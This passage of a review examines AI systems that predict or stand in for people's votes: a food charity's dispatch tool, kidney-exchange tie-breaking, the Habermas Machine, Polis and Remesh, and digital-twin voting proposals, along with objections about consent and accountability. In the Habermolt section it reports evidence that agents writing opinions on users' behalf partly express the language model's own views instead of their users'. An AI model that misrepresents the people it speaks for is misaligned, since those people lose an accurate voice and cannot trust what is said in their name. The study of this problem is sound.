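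The evidence that people considered the process fair comes from interviews. All participants said the charity's openness to different groups increased their trust in the system and in the charity. They had volunteered for the project and some had spent many hours with the researchers, so other people might be less enthusiastic. One donor said he trusted the system because he had come to know the people building it. One volunteer came to trust the charity less because the employees' models gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her.

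The models were also useful apart from the vote. Employees discovered that they disagreed about whether larger organisations should get priority, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than the employees had assumed.

### What the charity uses now

Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the system next. The charity's dispatchers now use a different tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which is part of a software platform for food rescue organisations. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, the tool came out of a partnership with Min Kyung Lee, who led the earlier study, and another researcher. It removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then ranks the rest for the dispatcher, who still makes the choice. Organisations rank higher if they are close to the donor or have not received food for a while.

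The published description of the tool mentions no individual preference models and no vote. The tool leaves out food insecurity in the surrounding area because the platform serves many cities and the data have gaps. An organisation moves up the list based on distance and time since the last donation, the two factors that the charity's employees weighted most heavily in the 2019 study. Donors, volunteers and recipients gave more equal weight to the features that measure need.

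In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge, a director at the platform, reports that deliveries to the quarter of sites with the fewest have doubled since the tool's launch, but gives no comparison group. Sites with unusually few deliveries would probably have received more later anyway, so the tool may have caused only part of the increase.

*A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes a system that picks which volunteers to notify about a delivery, and the charity has adopted its recommendations. The system predicts who will respond, but it does not combine people's views about who should get the food.

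### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. A computer program looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant, and several sets often tie. For example, one pair may be able to swap with either of two others, but not with both.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public opinion to break ties in a kidney exchange algorithm. They asked 100 online workers which features of a patient should matter. The most popular answers were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. The researchers used these to define eight types of patient. Each type was 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or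 no other major health problem. Another 289 online workers then compared all 28 pairs of types.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the 8,092 pooled answers gave each patient type a score. The most popular type, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, scored 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, and the least popular type scored 0.003. Because everyone compared every pair, the model ranks the types in the same order as Borda count.

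The program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then looks for the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that achieve this number, so the scores can never reduce the number of patients who get a kidney on a given day.

In 20 simulations of five years each, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, the most popular type found a match nearly twice as often as the least popular. The scores mainly affected pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB, and made little difference to other pairs.

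The scores are hard to interpret. If 90% of people prefer one type of patient to another, the preferred type's score is nine times as high. Noothigattu and colleagues object that the 90% measures how many people agree, not how much better they think the choice is. Suppose two patients are alike except that one would live a month longer after the transplant. If 99% of people chose that patient, that patient's score would be 99 times as high, although the benefit differs by only a month.

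Freedman and colleagues accept that saving a patient of their top type is not four times as important as saving one of the second type. They reran the simulations with scores that kept the same order but fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, and the results hardly changed. The sizes of the scores can still matter in particular cases. If the program must choose between saving one patient each of the top and bottom types and saving two of the second type, the first pair wins by 1.00 to 0.47 with the original scores but loses by 1.993 to 1.998 with the evenly spaced ones. Such conflicts seem to have been rare in the simulations.

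The objection would be much more serious if the scores could affect the number of transplants. One patient of the top type would then outweigh four of the second type, whose scores add up to only 0.945. Freedman and colleagues do not let the scores affect the number of transplants, because nobody in their survey compared different numbers of patients.

A follow-up study, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), dropped the single set of scores and used the same answers to estimate how the weights on the three features vary across the population. Each time a new pair enters the exchange, the program draws one set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that pair's kidney. This resembles random dictatorship with simulated voters, so an unpopular type of patient sometimes has priority.

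In the simulations, the average recipient ranked 3.24 out of 8 by the weights drawn for the donation, compared with 3.66 under the single set of scores and 4.06 with no scores at all. This measure favours the new method because it ranks recipients by the same weights the method used to choose them. A fairer test would use the answers of people whose data was not used to build the model.

Neither study used a real exchange. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in one, because the online workers may not represent the public and patients, donors and surgeons should take part. The later kidney studies by Boerstler, Keswani and their colleagues examined how stable people's answers are and did not test new ways of running an exchange.

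### The Habermas Machine

The food and kidney systems don't ask their voters to vote on each case. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines predicted and real votes within the same hour. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

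A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure has five steps:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements for the group. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which statements the group sees.
3. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the winner.
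4. Each person writes a criticism of the winning statement. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group ranks those too.
5. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The main comparison used 75 groups of six, each with one member chosen at random as mediator. Mediators were trained and earned a bonus for each statement that their group preferred. The other members compared the mediator's statement with one from the system, and preferred the system's 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when length was controlled for.

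In this comparison, the group saw only one statement from the system, and the predicted vote alone determined which one. But the result doesn't show how much the predicted vote contributed, because the system also had a language model trained to write such statements. The mediators were not professionals, and they wrote their statements without a long list of drafts to choose from.

Participants preferred the revised statement to the first winner 64% to 68% of the time. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side of the question rose from 23% to 39% after the discussion. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not move closer together. Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence in groups that preferred the human mediator's statement, so the convergence may come from the procedure rather than the AI. A later trial with 200 people chosen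 to represent the UK population gave similar results.

The statements represented minority opinions fairly well by the researchers' measure, which uses embeddings to place each text between agreement and disagreement. The minority made up 29% of the average divided group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The measure is rough, since the positions it assigned to people's opinions explained only 41% of the variation in their own ratings.

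Tessler and colleagues chose a voting rule that is independent of clones, so that nearly identical statements would not split the vote. The main article does not name the rule. Two well-known rules with this property, Schulze's rule and Ranked Pairs, are pairwise-majority consistent. Kahng and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, prediction errors can lead to the wrong result under rules of this kind.

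But that theorem concerns large electorates, and chance errors are the greater danger in a group of five. Suppose a group prefers one statement to another by three to two, and each person's predicted preference is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. The predicted majority is right only 62% of the time. Even if all five people agree, it is wrong about one time in ten. The real vote in the third step can correct a bad ranking of the statements on the ballot, but it can't restore a good statement that the predicted vote discarded. The article's main results don't include a test of how often the predicted and real winners matched.

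The 2025 essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* discusses whether AI mediation could make discussion larger, fairer and better informed at the same time. It concludes that this still requires empirical, technical and theoretical advances.

### Consultation platforms that fill in votes

Polis and Remesh work with far larger groups. Participants write proposals in their own words and vote for or against other people's, but nobody has time to read thousands of them. Lequeu and colleagues describe how the platforms fill in the missing votes, then use all the votes, including the filled-in ones, to group people with similar opinions, choose proposals that represent each group, and write summaries for organisers and officials. Taiwan used Polis when deciding how to regulate Uber and taxis, and the United Nations has used Remesh in peace-building.

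Polis fills in each missing vote on a proposal with the average vote on that proposal. This leaves the proposal's overall support unchanged but can make participants look more alike than they are. Officials decide whether to pass or reject proposals, and these predictions can influence them.

Suppose two camps have 100 people each. Everyone in the first supports a proposal and everyone in the second opposes it, so true support is 50%. If 30 people from the first camp and 10 from the second have voted, the average is 75% in favour. Filling in the missing votes with this average gives 82.5% support in the first camp and 67.5% in the second. A summary based on the completed votes would show both camps supporting the proposal, although the second unanimously opposes it.

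Remesh's method, which uses the text of the proposals and each person's other votes, could avoid this error if it learned to distinguish the camps. It could also make the opposite error by exaggerating their differences. Lequeu and colleagues call these failures artificial consensus and artificial conflict. Their tests showed that methods of similar accuracy can differ substantially in how well they preserve the overall pattern of votes.

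### What these systems have not tested

People make the final decision in all these systems except the kidney simulations. The predictions shorten a list or summarise opinion, and then a dispatcher, a discussion group or an official chooses. So none of the studies shows how well a virtual democracy would work if it made real decisions by itself for months or years.

The studies also provide little evidence on whether a predicted vote matches the real one. Lee and colleagues tested the food charity's models on single comparisons. They also showed participants the system's top twelve organisations for some donations and asked them to pick one, but did not report how often these picks matched the system's first choice. In a fuller test, all the voters would rank organisations for a sample of past donations. Each list would need to include some organisations ranked below the top twelve as well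 as the top twelve themselves, because otherwise the voters could not show that the system had overlooked a better one.

Participants in the kidney study compared every pair of patient types, so the study had a complete set of real votes on the eight types and did not need to predict any. It did not test whether the method works for new types of patient, or whether people would accept the tie-breaks after learning more about the patients' medical prospects.

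For the consultation platforms, Lequeu and colleagues compared predictions with real votes they had held back. But they had no real votes on proposals that participants had never seen, and they did not test whether officials would have decided differently with complete information.

The easiest test would use the Habermas Machine, because it predicts how people will rank the statements and the same people rank them minutes later. Researchers could compare the two sets of rankings to measure how often the predicted winner actually won, and whether the Borda count would have matched the real result more often than the rule the system used.

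## Whether a predicted vote can stand in for a vote

The argument for letting a predicted vote decide by itself, without a person's approval, is simple:

1. People's views should count in decisions that concern them.
2. People cannot vote on every such decision.
3. An accurate prediction of someone's vote preserves what matters about that vote.

If all this is true, a sufficiently accurate system may act on the predicted vote as if people had cast it.

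Whether people can vote depends on the case. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) presents AI proxies as an extension of representative democracy, which exists because people cannot all be in the room for every decision. But a self-driving car has a fraction of a second to decide, while citizens in a referendum have weeks and lack only the time to study each proposal. When a real vote is impossible, an engineer or a dispatcher would otherwise decide, so the predicted vote only has to be better than their decision. When people could vote, the prediction has to be good enough to justify not asking them.

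### What a vote does besides stating a preference

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) deny that an accurate prediction preserves what matters about a political vote. They recall Multivac, a computer in a 1955 Isaac Asimov story that interviews one voter a year and then decides who will run the country. They argue that even a machine that captured people's preferences in fine detail should not make binding decisions.

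One argument against replacing votes with predictions is that voting makes equality visible. Each voter decides how to mark their ballot, every ballot counts once, and everyone can see that it does. A language model infers preferences by a process that people can hardly follow, so they cannot give informed consent to it. Voting is also part of a system in which somebody has to justify the result. A language model can produce plausible reasons for any decision, but it is not committed to them or liable if they are wrong. People who believe that a machine knows best also have no standing to contest its decisions.

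The transparency objection has much less force against the food charity's system than against a language model, because a volunteer can read the few weights in a linear model and could check a small Borda count by hand. The other objections apply to any model, and the last one gets stronger as the model gets more accurate. Someone whose own model predicted a vote for the decision has to argue against that prediction, whereas someone who loses an election can say that the majority was wrong and try to change its mind.

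The objections also depend on what is at stake. Revel and Pénigaud write about states, which can force people to comply. A charity deciding which pantry gets bread doesn't force anyone to comply, and its volunteers can leave.

### Votes that discussion would change

A prediction based on past answers leaves out what people would have learned from one another. In a deliberative poll, a method introduced by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people answers a poll, studies the issue, discusses it in small groups and answers again, which shows how their views change. Fishkin treats the later answers as evidence of what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the question. A model trained on the earlier answers could mispredict how people would vote after deliberating, even if it predicted everyone's initial vote perfectly.

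A designer might try to predict the considered vote instead. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes AI proxies trained on each shareholder's preferences, and suggests that these proxies could eventually predict how people would vote if they had much more time, knowledge and resources. Deliberative polls offer a partial test, since researchers could predict participants' answers after discussion from their answers before it. But for a shareholder who never took part in a discussion, there is no considered vote to compare with the prediction. The operator can answer any objection by saying that the shareholder would agree if they knew more, and the shareholder cannot prove otherwise.

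Revel and Pénigaud doubt that there is a single true preference to predict. Secret and public ballots can give different results, and neither result is more truly the will of the people. Secrecy protects voters from pressure, while voting in public makes them accountable for their choice. A designer can make accuracy well defined by predicting the result of one specified procedure, such as a secret ballot after an hour's discussion, but the designer has then chosen the procedure for the voters.

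### Moral mistakes that cancel out

Conitzer and colleagues hope that individual moral mistakes cancel out when preferences are combined, which would be a further reason to trust a combined prediction. Suppose a moral question has a right answer and each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of finding it. The majority is then right 98% of the time. If a common prejudice lowers each voter's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 2% of the time.

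This argument also fits poorly with the aim of preserving people's votes, since Conitzer and colleagues accept that a learning algorithm may disagree with some of the human answers it learned from. A designer who appeals to both has to say which takes priority when a predicted vote looks wrong. The argument does not apply if no answer is right, because the votes then contain no mistakes to cancel.

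### Consent and responsibility

Nobody casts a predicted vote, so it is unclear who is accountable for the result. The voters judged imaginary cases months earlier, the designer chose the model, and the operator only ran it. Lequeu and colleagues mention this problem and warn against substituting inferred preferences for participation. They think inference can only complement a consultation that already has broad and representative participation.

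The simplest remedy is to hold the operator responsible. Revel and Pénigaud accept that companies, churches and states can answer for their decisions, because such organizations can keep to a consistent position. A charity that adopts a voting system can therefore answer for the system's choices as it would for its staff's, and it cannot then excuse a bad decision by saying that the voters wanted it.

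People should also know what their answers will be used for. Noothigattu and colleagues report that the Moral Machine website was originally built to study how people judge dilemmas, and that they only later thought of using the data to automate decisions. So 1.3 million visitors answered a questionnaire, and the system counted their answers as votes on who should die. The system was only a proof of concept, but a car that used it on the road would need a clearer mandate.

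Consent means little unless people can withdraw it, and how easily a system can remove someone depends on where it combines preferences. With separate models, the operator deletes one. With a summary model that uses the average weights β̄ of N voters, removing voter i gives the new average

(N·β̄ − βᵢ)/(N − 1),

provided that the operator has kept βᵢ. A pooled or hierarchical model needs retraining, because each person's answers have influenced the predictions for everyone else. Withdrawals can also distort the vote. If mostly sceptics leave, the remaining voters no longer represent the population.

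### Choosing the features

The designer decides which facts voters can consider before anyone answers a question. The Moral Machine data included gender and profession, but not the probability or degree of harm. Voters could therefore favour a female doctor over a male executive, but they could not say whether they would accept a small risk of death for one person to spare another from certain serious injury. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge both problems as limitations of their first version.

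Voting does not easily correct a bad list of features. Suppose 80% of voters give gender no weight and 20% give women an extra weight of 1. The average weight is 0.2, so if a car must hit either a man or a woman who are otherwise alike, it always spares the woman. The system cannot count the majority's zero weights as votes against using gender at all.

Leaving features out also involves moral judgement. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether it is relevant that one potential kidney recipient has made a large donation to medical research and another has not. They also describe a runaway train that will kill one person if nobody diverts it and a different person if somebody does. A description that lists only the deaths makes the two options identical, although many people think that diverting the train is wrong. Conitzer and colleagues suggest labelling one option as passive so that a system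 can consider the difference.

Designers can share these choices with the public, as the kidney-exchange researchers did, but the public may favor a feature that no fair system should use.

### Whether moral questions belong in a vote

Some moral questions may not be for a majority to settle. Conitzer and colleagues observe that most people consider it immoral to take a healthy patient's organs to save five others. Even if opinion changed and 60% of people approved, the patient would have the same right to live. On this view, predicting the vote more accurately does not help, because a vote is the wrong kind of evidence for such questions.

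Feffer and colleagues object to settling moral disagreements with a formula, partly because averaging can give a minority too little influence. They want designers to give disadvantaged groups an effective voice and to organise the discussions needed to reach an outcome acceptable to everyone. They also cite other researchers who argue that discussion combined with voting can produce better results than voting alone.

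Noothigattu and colleagues give the predicted vote a more modest role, as a fallback for cases that the law does not settle. A fallback is needed because philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing on them, and a car in a dilemma still has to act. Designers could add ethical principles over time, and the vote would decide any cases those principles did not cover.

Falling back on a vote works well for the food charity, where the organisations all have a reasonable claim, and for the kidney-exchange program, where public preferences only break ties. It works less well when the remaining options differ only in something that should not matter. If no law settles whether a car should hit a man or a woman, a vote can produce a decision based on gender, whereas a coin toss gives both the same chance. Somebody still has to decide which cases should go to a vote, because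 the fallback doesn't settle that.

### Correcting one's own model

Many of these objections are weaker if people can check and change what a system does in their name. *What role should artificial intelligence play in democratic processes?*, a page on Geneva's participation platform, participer.ge.ch, contains a proposal for a digital twin that votes in a citizen's place. Before each vote, the citizen would receive the twin's choice and the reasons for it, and could correct the choice or change the criteria behind it.

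*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that already works in a similar way, though users usually make their corrections afterwards. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, the agent joins open discussions, writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the proposed statements. Users need not know about most of these discussions. They can later change or withdraw the agent's contributions, and the platform then recalculates the winner using Schulze's rule.

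Few people would check all this without a reminder, so the platform sends each user a weekly email about one recent contribution. A language model picks the one most likely to misrepresent the user. But it judges contributions against the agent's own notes, so it can easily miss a mistake in the notes.

The platform's data suggest that such checks are necessary. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, with identical texts scoring 1. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison is weak evidence, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and the users interviewed may have held more varied views. Still, we would expect these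 results if the agents were partly expressing the language model's views instead of their users'.

The food charity relies instead on its dispatcher, who can override the system and explain the decision. But an override doesn't give the voters more control, and a busy dispatcher may just accept the top suggestion.

### Voting twice

The economists Hans Gersbach and César Martinelli propose a non-binding predicted vote. Swissinfo's *Digital citizens could shake up democracy in Switzerland and beyond* describes their proposal, in which every citizen has a digital twin that learns their political views and ethical values. A referendum has two rounds. The twins vote first, drawing on extensive factual information, and the public discusses the result. Citizens then cast their own votes and can change their twin's choice.

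Gersbach and Martinelli want to help people vote on local issues that the media rarely cover. Their design meets several of the objections to predicted votes, because discussion comes before the real vote and citizens make the final choice themselves. It also fits Revel and Pénigaud's view that AI summaries of public opinion should guide debate without settling it.

The twins' vote could still influence the real one. Swissinfo raises the concerns that people may not bother to choose differently once their twin has decided, and that the government would gain access to models of their political views. Martinelli replies that electoral authorities could coordinate and monitor the twins, much as they handle vote counting, and that humans would still make the final decision. How much humans would decide depends on whether the twins' choices count for citizens who skip the second round. If so,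 twins would cast most of the votes in a referendum with 45% turnout; otherwise, the first round is only a kind of opinion poll.

Gersbach has also proposed Assessment Voting, in which a random, representative group of citizens votes in a first round without models, and their result starts the public debate. A group of 1,000 people would give a margin of error of about three percentage points and avoid the errors that language models share. The twins' main advantage over such a group is that they also give each citizen a suggestion based on that citizen's own views.

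Gersbach now leads a 2026–2031 research project on these ideas. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Trustworthy AI Voting Assistants and Supported Democracy*, the team will build a prototype voting assistant and analyse "voting twice". It plans controlled experiments and, where possible, pilots in Swiss referendums.

### Whether people would accept it

Most evidence on acceptance concerns AI in government generally. Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2019 survey in eight European countries in which 25% of respondents said they would let AI make important national decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich that compared AI with human decision-makers in public administration. Participants considered AI less legitimate overall. They accepted it more when it supported human decision-makers, and consistently rejected fully autonomous decisions.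 Both results predate current AI systems. People may also be more willing to accept a system that counts their predicted votes than one that decides on other grounds.

People would probably accept the system more readily if it were voluntary. Swissinfo cites a 2023 University of Zurich survey in which 62% of respondents favoured using digital twins in medicine, but 87% opposed a mandatory twin of their own body. Attitudes to a political twin may differ, since a patient benefits directly from better treatment.

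*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes a user study in which people took part in group decisions through interviews, voting or both. They judged legitimacy partly by whether they could see how the group had reached its decision, and one wanted a sentence or two on why a proposal had failed. Another said, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". High approval in a pilot may therefore mean only that most participants liked the decisions. A better test would be to ask the people whose predicted votes lost, and those whose models had voted against their real wishes.
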